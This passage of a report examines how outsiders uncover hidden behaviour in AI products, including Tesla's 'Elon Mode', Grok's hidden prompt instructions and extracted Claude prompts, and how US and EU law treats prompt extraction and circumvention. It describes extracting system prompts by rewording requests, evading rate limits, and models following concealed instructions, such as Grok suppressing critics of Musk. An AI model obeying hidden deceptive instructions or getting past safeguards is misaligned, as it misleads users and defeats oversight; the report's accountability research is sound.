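Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, can steer a car but requires the driver to stay ready to take over. It alerts drivers who don't apply some force to the steering wheel, a feature that owners call the "nag". In June 2023 a researcher known as greentheonly, who studies Tesla's software, reported a setting that turned the nag off. In a post quoted by Tesla North's *Federal Regulators Probe Tesla's 'Elon Mode' Amid Safety Concerns* (2023), he wrote that drivers could not see the setting and that it could be controlled remotely. He nicknamed the setting "Elon Mode", and the press used the name. According to Electrek, he chose the nickname because the setting's name in the software suggested a mode for "executive testing".

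On 26 July the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered Tesla to provide information about changes to its driver monitoring. NHTSA said in the order that owners might be able to change the settings and drive "for extended periods" without a prompt to touch the wheel, and warned in its covering letter that this could make drivers less attentive. Tesla had until 25 August to answer.

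The finding very probably caused NHTSA's demand. The demand came six weeks after the post and concerned the same function, and Fung's *Washington investigates Tesla's 'Elon Mode' autopilot* links the regulator's concern to the recent discovery of the setting. The researcher had shown that the setting existed, but not how many people could turn it on, which was what NHTSA was asking. The danger on the road depended on that number. Tesla North thought an ordinary owner would need hacking skills to turn it on. A regulator can require the company to say who has used a setting, which a researcher cannot learn by studying the software in one car.

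### The crash data in the Benavides case

Two years later the same researcher's work played a part in a trial. In 2019 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on hit a couple standing beside their parked car in Key Largo, Florida. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Their lawyers wanted a file that Tesla calls a collision snapshot, which would show what the car's cameras had detected before the crash. For years Tesla said it did not have the data.

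In 2024 the lawyers obtained the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports that greentheonly was by then advising them, and he recovered the data from the units. The data showed that the cameras had detected Benavides Leon. In a Washington Post report carried by The Spokesman-Review, greentheonly said that "for any reasonable person, it was obvious the data was there". He spoke anonymously because he feared retribution, and he did not testify.

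He was independent of Tesla but was working for one side in a lawsuit. That gave him access to hardware that a hobbyist would never have received, but also a client with an interest in the result. The data came from one wrecked car, so people can't repeat this finding at home as they can with NeuralHash. Tesla's own recording was a better safeguard. Tesla disclosed that it had the recording only after he had recovered a copy, according to Pixel Envy's *Tesla Had Fatal Crash Recording*. The company was then in a good position to show any errors in the recovered data.

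On 1 August 2025 a federal jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla in two consolidated cases, which Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) identifies as Benavides v. Tesla and Angulo v. Tesla. Local 10's *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* (2025) describes the trial as the first of its kind involving Autopilot. On 29 August Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the families' lawyers had misled the jury by bringing up Elon Musk (Condon, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025).

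The families' lawyers told CBS News that their most important evidence was a video of the crash that included data from the Autopilot computer. Lawyers have reason to praise evidence they worked hard to get, and jurors heard three weeks of other testimony, so it is impossible to say whether Tesla would have won without the video. But the recovery gave the jury a record of what the car had detected, which Tesla had said for years was gone.

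## When a finding leads to change, and when it does not

Persona closed its exposed test site within half an hour of its security team learning about the researchers' post. Proctorio rejected the findings about its face detection and announced no correction. Most other companies' responses fell between these two.

| Finding | Who or what confirmed it | Who responded | How quickly | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
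| Copilot's blocklist (2021) | A researcher decoded it from the product | GitHub | By December 2022 | A general notice about filters |
| Proctorio's face detection (2021) | Identical results from public models | Proctorio | Not clear | No announced correction |
| Apple's NeuralHash (August 2021) | A working copy, then Apple | Apple | About two weeks to postpone photo scanning | Apple cancelled the plan in 2022, but the model stayed on its devices |
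| Tesla's hidden "nag" setting (June 2023) | One researcher's study of the software | US road-safety regulator | Six weeks | A demand for data; the later outcome is unclear |
| Tesla's crash data (2024) | Tesla's own recording | A federal jury | August 2025 | A $243 million verdict, which Tesla challenged |
| Names that stopped ChatGPT (November 2024) | Repeated tests, then OpenAI | OpenAI | Days | A fix for one name, while several stayed blocked |
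| Grok's order to ignore critics of Musk and Trump (February 2025) | An xAI co-founder | xAI | Same day | The order went, but answers were still softer in April |
| Grok's "white genocide" replies (May 2025) | xAI | xAI | Hours | Published prompts, with gaps |
| Grok's antisemitic posts (July 2025) | The public prompt, then xAI | xAI | About a day | A similar "politically incorrect" line returned three days later |
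| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views (July 2025) | Users' tests, then xAI | xAI | Within six days | A new instruction to answer independently |
| Grok's companion prompts (August 2025) | Text on xAI's website | No visible response | – | Several personas still available in January 2026 |
| ChatGPT's model switching (September 2025) | Data from the app, then OpenAI | OpenAI | One day | An explanation, but no way to turn it off |
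| Claude's "soul document" (late 2025) | Ten near-identical extractions, then Anthropic | Anthropic | Days to confirm, seven weeks to publish | A public constitution |
| Persona's exposed code (February 2026) | Persona | Persona | Half an hour | A ban on such files and an outside code review |
| Fable 5's hidden limits (June 2026) | Anthropic's own system card | Anthropic | Days | Visible notices |

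The table probably makes publicity look more effective than it is, because findings that companies ignored and journalists never covered are missing from it.

### What the quick responses had in common

Companies acted fastest when they could fix the problem by editing a sentence or taking down a page. xAI could delete the instruction protecting Musk and Trump in a minute, and it had no respectable argument for keeping it. If Proctorio had accepted Satheesan's measurements, it would have had to replace its face detector and answer questions about students it had already assessed. But a company can also easily put a deleted sentence back, as xAI showed in July 2025.

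It also helped when anyone could repeat the test. People with an X account could ask Grok the same question on the same afternoon, which would have made a denial hard to sustain. But this was not always enough. Anyone could also type the other blocked names into ChatGPT, yet OpenAI left several of them blocked, perhaps because of complaints or privacy requests it didn't want to discuss.

Rehberger's experience suggests that press attention matters a great deal. xAI closed his private reports about Grok, including one involving its system prompt, without treating them as serious. Two months later, xAI dealt with another fault in Grok's prompt on the day it became a public embarrassment. The comparison is imperfect because the faults were different, but a researcher choosing between a private report and a public post would notice the difference in xAI's response.

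Regulators and courts move more slowly but have powers that outsiders lack. In the two Tesla cases, a regulator could demand the company's data and a jury could award damages.

These conditions matter little if the company wants to keep the behaviour or the law requires it. Naseh and colleagues measured DeepSeek's political censorship more thoroughly than anyone has measured most of the faults in the table. Chinese models released since then still refuse political questions, as one would expect given Chinese rules. OpenAI kept its safety routing because it thought the routing protected people in distress, and it answered the complaints with an explanation.

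Some evidence suggests that Grok improved over the longer term. Lin and colleagues counted four instructions that worked against users in Grok-1's prompt and six in Grok-2's. The count reached zero by Grok-4, then rose to two in Grok-4.2. Across their sample, the share of products with at least one such instruction fell from 67% in the first quarter of 2025 to 19% in the third, then rose to 29% in the fourth. The scandals may have contributed to these declines, but the Grok counts are tiny and each quarter's sample contains different products.

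### Publishing the prompt

Anthropic started publishing prompts without being forced to by a scandal. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reported that Alex Albert, its head of developer relations, announced the move on 26 August 2024. Experts welcomed the move on ethical grounds but also saw it as an attempt to gain an edge over competitors such as OpenAI. The earliest prompts in Anthropic's archive date from July 2024.

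The prompts are dated, so outsiders can follow policy changes without extracting anything. Neumann and colleagues found that Claude's prompt at first allowed some creative writing with sexual or violent themes, but within months prohibited graphic versions. Readers can also see how Anthropic wants Claude to discuss Anthropic. The company suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison quotes, requires Claude to describe this factually, give no personal opinions on the controls, and refer users to Anthropic's statement for more. Readers can judge for themselves from the wording whether this is even-handed.

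Few companies publish their system prompts. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of eight AI companies, found that Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their leading systems, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts for its chat products, which leaves xAI out. The two sources may disagree about what counts as publishing, since xAI had already failed once to publish everything it was running.

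Anthropic's archive leaves out tool descriptions and some versions of its prompts. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) had to use leaked text to study the tool instructions. Anthropic also says that its updates to the published prompts don't apply to the API, so a customer of the kettle shop would learn little from the archive about the shop's assistant. Unlike Anthropic's archive, xAI's collection includes text that the company adds to API requests.

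Extracting prompts remains useful after a company starts publishing them, because readers can't tell from the published text alone whether it is complete and current. The Future of Life Institute wrote in late 2025 that xAI regularly released "the full text" of its prompts, although that July the company had been running instructions missing from its published files. Someone who extracted the live prompt and compared it with the published one might have caught the difference before xAI admitted it.

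### What the US government asks vendors to disclose

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors can offer their system prompts, test results or other documents as evidence of neutrality. The order allows partisan judgments that the user asked for or can readily see, so it treats a hidden slant more strictly than an open one.

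The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to request four things from every vendor: a policy on acceptable use, a summary document about the model or system, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. System prompts are among the optional details that an agency may request if it thinks the planned use calls for them, as are the types of output that filters restrict and any prompts or filters that a reseller has added to another company's model. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

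Some agencies have gone further. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting staff dated 8 May, includes a clause for new AI contracts. If the government asks, the contractor must provide enough information to describe the "system prompts and safety policies that materially affect model behavior". A summary of them might satisfy that wording. The contractor must also give notice before making important changes to safety policies or content moderation, but that rule doesn't mention system prompts. If a contractor breaks the clause and doesn't fix the breach in time, the department can withhold payment.

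The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed a stricter rule on 17 June 2026. According to a law firm's analysis, Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), contractors could not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output through system prompts, training or other settings, and would have to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes. Notice would help an agency keep track of its product, but it could also delay urgent fixes. OpenAI used a quick prompt edit to reduce ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, and a month's delay would have left users with the fault for longer. The GSA published the clause as a draft for comment (General Services Administration, 2026), and the comment period closed on 3 August.

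The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model the chapter covers. The European code and the American rules both give officials or evaluators a way to see prompts, but neither requires companies to publish them. An American agency could ask about an instruction like Grok's order to ignore certain sources only if it was buying the product, and it would have to think to raise the question.

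### Objections to publishing findings

Publication can help people get around safeguards. In its prompt for Opus 4.7, for example, Anthropic tells Claude not to give precise diet or exercise figures to a user who shows signs of disordered eating. Someone who has read this could hide the signs. Anthropic publishes the rule anyway, and a company that kept it private could not count on it staying private. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 research papers and found consistently high success rates for extracting prompts across different methods and models, although some defences reduced them.

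Patsakis and colleagues examined prompts from 62 companies and found that 35 used at least one defence against hostile instructions. For most of the 35, the only defence was an instruction not to reveal the prompt. Since most of the prompts had become public through extraction, they concluded that such orders "should not be read as an effective boundary mechanism". A developer should therefore assume that users will eventually read the prompt, and keep passwords and other secrets out of it. Most developers already seem to keep secrets out. An automated scan of the 407 prompts flagged possible secrets in four files, but none of the four contained a real password or key.

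The objection is stronger for blocklists, because a changed spelling may get past them. A researcher can reduce the harm by describing the kinds of words on the list and giving a few examples. That would have been enough to show that Copilot blocked political terms as well as insults.

Rivals can also copy a published prompt, and a good prompt can be valuable. ChatGPT's study mode guides students towards an answer instead of giving it to them. OpenAI built it from instructions it wrote with teachers and education specialists, and Willison noted that these instructions had created "an entirely new feature". He extracted what he believed was their full text in July 2025, and a competitor could have done the same.

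There is less copying than one might expect, given how many prompts are already public. Patsakis and colleagues found that the prompts of two coding assistants, Devin and Amp, were very similar in meaning (0.915 on a scale where 1 is identical) but had almost no wording in common (0.014). Word-for-word overlap was concentrated in a few pairs of products. In one pair, Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser and Perplexity's browser assistant, 40% of the five-word sequences in one prompt also appear in the other. The texts don't show who copied whom, or whether both followed a common convention. A researcher can avoid most of the risk of copying by publishing the disputed sentence with enough context to judge it, and giving the full prompt only to people who need to verify it.

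A company might respond to exposure by moving a rule somewhere harder to see. For instance, it could train the model to avoid cheap kettles and delete the instruction from the prompt. None of the cases in the table clearly shows this, though Grok's softer answers in April 2025 are consistent with it. The best protection is to keep testing the product after the instruction is gone. Those tests can show that the old behaviour has survived, but they usually can't show where the company moved the rule, so they only partly answer this objection.

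Researchers also concentrate on famous products. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 210 of the 407 prompts that Patsakis and colleagues studied, just over half. This makes some sense, because a fault in ChatGPT affects far more people than a fault in a shop's AI assistant. But nobody checks the shop's assistant for its customers, and publicity about Grok does little to help them.

Finally, a recovered prompt soon goes out of date. xAI changed the instructions for Grok's account on X several times in one week of July 2025, and on 15 July it removed a line that had been in place for only a few days. An old extraction is therefore often wrong about the current product. It is still evidence of what the company did at the time, if the researcher recorded the date and kept proof. xAI later fixed the February version of Grok, but the fix did not help anyone that version had already misled.

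### Confidential audits as an alternative

The confidential audits that Lin and colleagues propose would avoid several of these problems. Before release, independent auditors would check each prompt for manipulation, conflicts of interest, missing safeguards and unfairness. If a prompt failed, the auditors would return it with a detailed report and advice on how to fix it. The public could see which products had a certificate, but rivals and attackers would learn little. A shop's chatbot could get the same scrutiny as ChatGPT.

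Such an audit would probably have caught some of the faults that outsiders found. An auditor who compared the prompt for Grok's therapist with the warning on xAI's website would have seen that they contradicted each other. The auditor would also have noticed Operator's instruction to deny recognising a face. The audit would have been less useful in May 2025, when someone changed Grok's prompt long after any pre-release review. If xAI had sent an auditor its incomplete published files in July 2025, the auditor would have approved the wrong text.

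An auditor might have passed Grok's July instructions even after reading the right text. One of them told Grok to reply "just like a human". When Lin and colleagues audited other prompts, their experts placed some instructions to imitate humans in the "gray area", as worrying but not clearly problematic. Grok's instructions became dangerous when several of them were combined with a thread full of hostile posts, and an auditor would be more likely to discover this by running the bot than by reading its prompt.

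Neumann and colleagues call this a general weakness of regulating prompts. The same instruction can have different effects on different models, and small changes in wording can matter, so an auditor can't assume that a sentence that worked in one product will work in another. Companies also revise prompts so often that investigators may struggle to tell which version was active on a given day. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a company satisfies the rules by submitting a well-written prompt, but its product behaves differently.

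They find versions of this problem in current policy. The White House instructions let agencies ask for system prompts but give no method for testing whether a model follows them. The European code does better by giving the prompt to the model's evaluators, but it doesn't require a record of changes or a new evaluation when the prompt changes. Neither policy fully covers products whose instructions come from several companies. The White House instructions let an agency ask what a reseller has added, but the European code doesn't cover layers added by other businesses.

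Neumann and colleagues recommend testing the system's behaviour as well as reading its prompt, recording each version with the reasons for the change, and examining how the layers of instructions interact. An audit scheme that did all this would be much stronger than a single reading before release, but it would cost more, and small businesses might struggle to pay for it. The auditors would still depend on the developer to hand over the prompt it was really using. Independent researchers could help check this by extracting the live prompt from time to time and sending it to the auditor, who could compare it with the certified version without publishing either.

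## Anti-circumvention law and AI research

Researchers who extract live prompts take some legal risk, and they would still take it if they did so for an auditor. In the United States, part of that risk comes from section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998, mainly to stop people breaking the digital locks on films, music and software. It matters for AI products because copyright protects most software, and companies put much of theirs behind passwords or encryption.

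### What section 1201 prohibits

A company suing under the main prohibition has to prove that a copyrighted work exists, that a technological measure "effectively controls access" to it, and that the defendant circumvented the measure. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out the definitions. A measure controls access if people ordinarily have to apply "information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password is information, and decryption is a process. Circumvention means decrypting or descrambling the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the owner's authority.

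A company suing over circumvention doesn't have to prove that anyone infringed its copyright. Appeals courts disagree about whether the circumvention must be connected to infringement. The Federal Circuit, a specialist court in Washington, required a connection in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), but the court that covers California and other western states rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). Under *MDY*, a researcher who decrypts a program to study it can be liable even if they copy nothing unlawfully.

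Damages range from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). If a court treated every automated question to a chatbot as a separate act, the damages for 10,000 questions would be at least $2 million. A court can reduce the damages for someone who had no reason to know they were breaking the law. A first criminal offence carries up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine, but only if the person acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. Most academic work would not meet that condition.

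Section 1201 also bans making or supplying tools designed mainly for circumvention. A researcher who publishes working code so that others can repeat a finding may therefore risk liability even if the original study was lawful.

Congress included permanent exceptions for libraries, law enforcement, reverse engineering, encryption research, the protection of minors, personal information and security testing. They are narrower than their names suggest. The reverse-engineering exception is for people who need to make their own program work with someone else's. The encryption exception covers only research into flaws in encryption, and security testing needs permission from the computer's owner or operator. The exception for personal information lets people disable a feature that secretly collects data about them, but it doesn't cover a general study of what an app calculates from their photographs.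 None of these exceptions clearly protects a researcher who wants to know whether a model fails to detect Black faces, or whether a shop has told its assistant to hide cheaper products.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions from the prohibition for particular uses of particular kinds of work. The Librarian acts on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office and must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. Applicants must show that section 1201 is probably hindering lawful uses, or probably will within three years. An exemption doesn't override contracts or other laws, or lift the ban on tools. Most people need help to use an exemption, as NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) points out,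 so the ban on tools can make an exemption almost useless.

### A hidden prompt, a banned account and an encrypted model

In the simplest case, a customer asks a kettle shop's AI assistant to repeat its instructions, and it does. Copyright probably protects a system prompt of several thousand words, but no technological measure controls access to this one, so the customer hasn't circumvented anything.

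The answer is less clear if the developer has trained the model to keep its prompt secret and the customer gets the text anyway by rewording the request. NTIA concluded that this would be circumvention, but the Register disagreed. She reasoned that such safeguards don't require users to supply any information or complete any process, since "a near infinite variety of prompts" gets past them. Her other reason was that a product handles a cleverly worded prompt like any other.

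Her reasoning fits the research that applicants had shown her, in which people tried to get harmful answers from chatbots they were already using. It fits a hidden prompt less well, because the safeguard does keep users from reading the prompt, even though it lets through thousands of ordinary questions. NTIA's reading also has a weakness, because the definition describes something like a lock with a key, and an instruction to show the prompt to nobody gives no user a key. A court could reasonably accept either reading. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, has made a section 1201 claim in its lawsuits over prompt extraction.

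The Register and NTIA agreed that it is not circumvention for a researcher suspended for testing a platform's chatbot to sign up again with another email address and credit card, because the platform itself issued the new login. The Register noted that most district courts have taken the same view of people who use a valid password without permission. NTIA warned that the opposite rule would turn everyday disputes between websites and their users into section 1201 cases, and possibly criminal ones. Guessing a password or breaking into the platform's servers would be different. The platform's terms may forbid the second account, but breaking them is a separate matter from circumvention.

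Decrypting a model on a phone is the riskiest of these acts, because the statutory definition of circumvention explicitly includes decryption. Owning the phone or publishing only error rates wouldn't help the researcher. The company would still have to show that the encryption protects a copyrighted work, and the Register observed that it is not yet settled whether copyright covers AI models. Training produces a model's weights automatically, so they may have no human author. But an encrypted file can also contain ordinary program code, which copyright does protect.

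A temporary exemption might apply, depending on what the researcher wants to find out. The exemption for security research covers good-faith work on a lawfully acquired device. A researcher could probably use it to decrypt a face-recognition model and test whether an attacker can fool it, but could not safely rely on it to test whether the same model works worse on Black faces. The exemption for "jailbreaking" phones wouldn't help, because it covers adding and removing software.

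### The petition for AI research

In 2023, Jonathan Weiss asked the Copyright Office for an exemption covering "generative AI models, solely for the purpose of researching biases". The Office called the request Class 4. Weiss proposed no wording for the rule and didn't take part in the hearings, so other people made most of the arguments for it.

The Hacking Policy Council (HPC), an industry group that campaigns for legal protection of security research, wanted a much wider exemption. So did HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws, and a group called OpenPolicy. They asked the Office to cover all kinds of AI, and research into both bias and other harmful output, including copyright infringement and sexual images. Academics from MIT, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere supported them, filing as the Joint Academic Researchers. HPC changed its term from "alignment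 research" to "trustworthiness research" at the academics' suggestion. Its draft, based on the security exemption, required researchers to avoid harming the public and to use their results mainly to make AI more trustworthy.

The applicants said that researchers feared being sued as well as losing their accounts. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) argued in an August letter that the large number of signatures on an open letter about the subject showed how likely a chilling effect was. According to NTIA, more than 350 academics had signed the open letter.

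They also had support within government. In April 2024 the Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote that research into bias and harmful output could play a "similar, critical, role" to security research. Its support was significant because its lawyers prosecute hacking and had little reason to make it easier. Senator Mark Warner sent a supportive letter in May.

NTIA conditionally supported an exemption in September, and wanted to drop HPC's requirement that researchers use a lawfully acquired device or have the operator's permission. It pointed out that most of the research took place without the operator's permission. NTIA doubted that account rules and limits on the number of questions were access controls. It asked the Register to say so plainly if she agreed, and to grant the exemption if she disagreed.

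Opponents of the exemption included groups representing film studios, record companies, news publishers and app developers. The organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs worried that the exemption would cover a disc player with an AI feature. Others said the applicants hadn't identified any digital lock they needed to break, and that Congress should decide such a new question. They also argued that the real obstacle was the platforms' terms of service, which the Copyright Office cannot change.

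### Why the Register refused

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusal on 18 October 2024. The Library of Congress (2024) adopted final rules based on her recommendations, effective ten days later. Perlmutter accepted that the research was valuable and that any copying it might involve was probably fair use. She narrowed the request to generative AI that companies run online, because the applicants had given no examples of research on devices, and this removed the concern about disc players. The request still failed because she thought the obstacles researchers faced did not come from section 1201.

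Part of her reasoning was practical and, for online research, hard to dispute. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can ban a researcher, limit the number of questions or change the model halfway through a study, and an exemption would not prevent any of this. She quoted a paper in which some of the applicants conceded that "Legal safe harbors still do not prevent account suspensions".

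Besides second accounts and cleverly worded prompts, her legal analysis covered rate limits, which cap how many questions a user can send in a given period. She wrote that rate limits require users to refrain from doing something, whereas an access control requires them to supply something. Users can deal with a limit by waiting longer between questions, which OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do, or by sending questions from changing internet addresses. She thought that changing addresses was probably not circumvention either, but called the evidence on this thin.

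She also looked for research that section 1201 had stopped. In one study, researchers had run only a small experiment on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated tests led to suspensions. They didn't mention fear of being sued for circumvention. Midjourney, an image generator, had banned Reid Southen after he reported that it could reproduce copyrighted images, and had added a general threat of "legal action" to its terms of service. The threat didn't mention section 1201, and Southen opened two more accounts anyway and finished the project. Several other teams had tested ChatGPT and similar products without apparent trouble.

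The applicants named no project that anyone had abandoned because of section 1201. Requiring such an example is a demanding test, because people seldom write up studies they decided not to do. NTIA was willing to accept the researchers' own accounts of being deterred. But the Register had another good reason for refusing, because exempting ordinary prompting for one kind of research could let companies argue that everyone else who did it was breaking the law.

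The applicants had asked the Office to state clearly if it thought the measures they described fell outside section 1201. Although it refused the exemption, it said so for most of those measures. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which set up HPC, titled its article *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, but emphasised that "this is not an exemption". Courts don't have to follow the Register's views, which she based on limited evidence and repeatedly qualified with words such as "unlikely".

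Her decision left device research worse off than chatbot research. She saw no example of device research, although outsiders had taken Apple's NeuralHash model from an iPhone in 2021. Her practical argument also fails for devices, because closing an account doesn't stop someone from studying a file already on their phone. If the file is encrypted, section 1201 may be the main obstacle, and an exemption would remove it. The Center likewise thinks the section probably still bans bypassing encryption for AI research that isn't about security.

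The Register also declined NTIA's request to interpret the security exemption as covering biased or discriminatory output. She wrote that nobody had formally applied to expand that exemption, and that it would have left most of the applicants' problems unsolved because it requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission.

In the same proceeding, people who study cars got more of what they wanted. Owners and lessees, or anyone acting for them, may now bypass access controls to obtain a vehicle's operational data. A Tesla owner could probably rely on this to recover a record of a crash. It is less clear that it would help people hit by the car or their families, such as those in the Benavides case, because they were not acting for the owner.

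### Two rulings on automated searches

The Register's doubts about whether bypassing rate limits counts as circumvention look less reassuring after two court rulings in summer 2026. Both involved SerpApi, a Texas company that automatically collects Google's search results and sells them. Google tries to block automated visitors with software called SearchGuard, which sends unfamiliar browsers a test. A person's browser normally passes without the person noticing.

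Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 for evading SearchGuard, and a federal judge in California dismissed all its claims on 20 July 2026. As PPC Land explains, Google's own complaint showed that many search results contain nothing protected by copyright, so the judge permanently dismissed the claims about those results. She let Google try again on results that include a panel with licensed pictures, if it could show that the pictures' owners had authorised SearchGuard.

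Google lost on the requirements of a copyrighted work and the owner's authority, but the judge found that it had adequately alleged circumvention. Google alleged that SerpApi disguised its automated searches as human ones and shared a solved test with browsers that had never taken it.

Google filed a narrower complaint on 10 August, and two weeks later SerpApi asked the court to dismiss it, according to Shopifreaks' *SerpApi moves to dismiss Google’s amended DMCA complaint* (2026). Google now relies on agreements with the companies that supply its pictures. SerpApi objects that Google hasn't produced or quoted the agreements, and hasn't alleged that any of them mentions technology for blocking automated visitors.

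Reddit did better in New York with a similar complaint about SearchGuard. It sued SerpApi and Perplexity, an AI search company, for taking Reddit posts from Google's results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court let most of the section 1201 claims go ahead. The defendants argued that SearchGuard couldn't control access to pages that any person could read. The court rejected this, comparing SearchGuard to a door that recognises residents' faces and stays shut for other visitors. Reddit had also described the terms of its agreement with Google, whereas Google had not described the terms of its agreements with its picture suppliers.

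The judges in these early rulings assumed that the allegations were true. Still, disguising thousands of automated questions to a chatbot is closer to what SerpApi allegedly did than to opening a second account. An AI company would find it easier than Google to show that the copyright owner authorized the protection, because the company usually owns the software it is protecting. It might have more trouble identifying a copyrighted work that the questions reached, because a chatbot's replies may have no human author and the Register doubted that people who use online chatbots get access to the model itself. A researcher can reduce the risk by staying within the rate limits and not disguising automated questions, although the study will take longer.

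### The proceeding now open

The Copyright Office is now considering exemptions for October 2027 to October 2030. On 28 October 2026 it announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption that someone had petitioned to renew, except the one for repairing medical devices, which had met serious opposition. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists security research among the renewal requests, so that exemption will probably continue. But a renewal keeps the existing wording, so it won't extend the exemption to research on bias.

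The U.S. Copyright Office has grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, including the contested one on medical devices. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) names only Class 8, which concerns repair, and so leaves open whether any class covers AI research. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. The deadline for new petitions passed in August. If none of the ten classes covers AI research, supporters of an exemption for it will probably have to wait for the next proceeding, about three years away.

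Whenever researchers next apply for an exemption from section 1201, they will need stronger evidence than in 2024. They would have to identify a particular lock, show that it protects a copyrighted work, and describe research that section 1201 has stopped or restricted. An encrypted model on a phone would be a better example than a chatbot. It would also help if a university's lawyers had advised a team not to decrypt such a model, and the team was willing to say so publicly.

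### The European rules

European Union law gives people a clearer right to study software. Under the Software Directive of 2009, anyone entitled to use a program may observe, study and test it to work out the ideas behind it, while running it in ways their licence allows. A contract can't take this right away. The EU's Court of Justice held in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012) that copyright doesn't protect what a program does, as opposed to the code that does it. A researcher who runs thousands of pictures through a lawfully installed app and records the results therefore has a good defence under copyright law.

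The directive is stricter about decompiling, which means turning a finished program back into something close to its original code. People may decompile a program without permission when this is indispensable for making their own program work with it, but they can't use what they learn for unrelated purposes. In *Top System v. Belgium* (2021), the court also allowed a lawful buyer to decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it works, subject to any terms in the contract. A researcher might describe bias in a model as such an error, but the ruling concerned a buyer who wanted working software and may not protect someone who decompiles a program to publish its faults.

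EU law also treats circumvention differently for software and for other works. For software, the Software Directive targets people who distribute tools whose only intended purpose is to defeat its protection, or who hold such tools for commercial purposes. It doesn't require member states to ban the act of circumvention. For films, music and other works, the Copyright Directive of 2001 requires a ban on circumvention by people who know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that they are doing it. Which rule applies to an encrypted model may therefore depend on whether its weights count as a computer program, another kind of protected work or neither, which EU law hasn't settled.

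## Terms of service, account bans and computer-crime law

Researchers can breach a contract even if they don't break a digital lock. People who sign up for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok have to accept the company's terms of service, which restrict many of the methods outsiders use to study these products. The terms bind only the people who accept them. Someone who types a question into an online shop's chat window probably has no agreement with the AI company behind it, though the shop may have its own terms.

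### What the terms prohibit

For individual users, the main documents are OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Google's general terms (2026), and the acceptable use policy (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI. Meta's terms vary by product. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents, has compared versions of the terms for the Meta Model API, which businesses use to build on Meta's models. Meta has separate terms for its Meta Platforms Technologies products, such as headsets.

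| Terms and date | Reverse engineering | Extraction | Bypassing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 1 January 2026 | No attempts to "discover the source code or underlying components" | No automated extraction of "data or Output" | No bypassing of "protective measures or safety mitigations" |
| Anthropic, 8 October 2025 | No reducing the services "to human-readable form" | No scraping or harvesting of data unless the terms permit it | No "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures" |
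| Google, 30 July 2026 | None that aims "to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information" | No automated collection where a page's instructions to software forbid it | No "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" outside Google's own testing programmes |
| SpaceXSI, 14 August 2026 | No seeking "to obtain the source code", including that of models | No "scraping, harvesting or reselling any Input or Output" | None without a place on an official red team (a group of authorised testers) or written consent |
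| Meta Model API, 5 August 2026 | Banned in Meta's separate terms for headsets and similar products | No extracting "any data from the Services" unless the terms permit it | No attempts to "gain unauthorized access" |

OpenAI's wording was still the same when ConductAtlas checked it in October 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, Meta updated its API terms again on 2 October, adding rules for customers who use its models through another company's cloud service.

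None of the clauses in the table mentions system prompts. OpenAI's term "underlying components" could easily cover them. Anthropic's ban on reducing its services to human-readable form fits poorly, because a system prompt is already in plain English. Google's terms don't define "adversarial prompting", so a direct request to see the instructions might not count, though a disguised one probably would.

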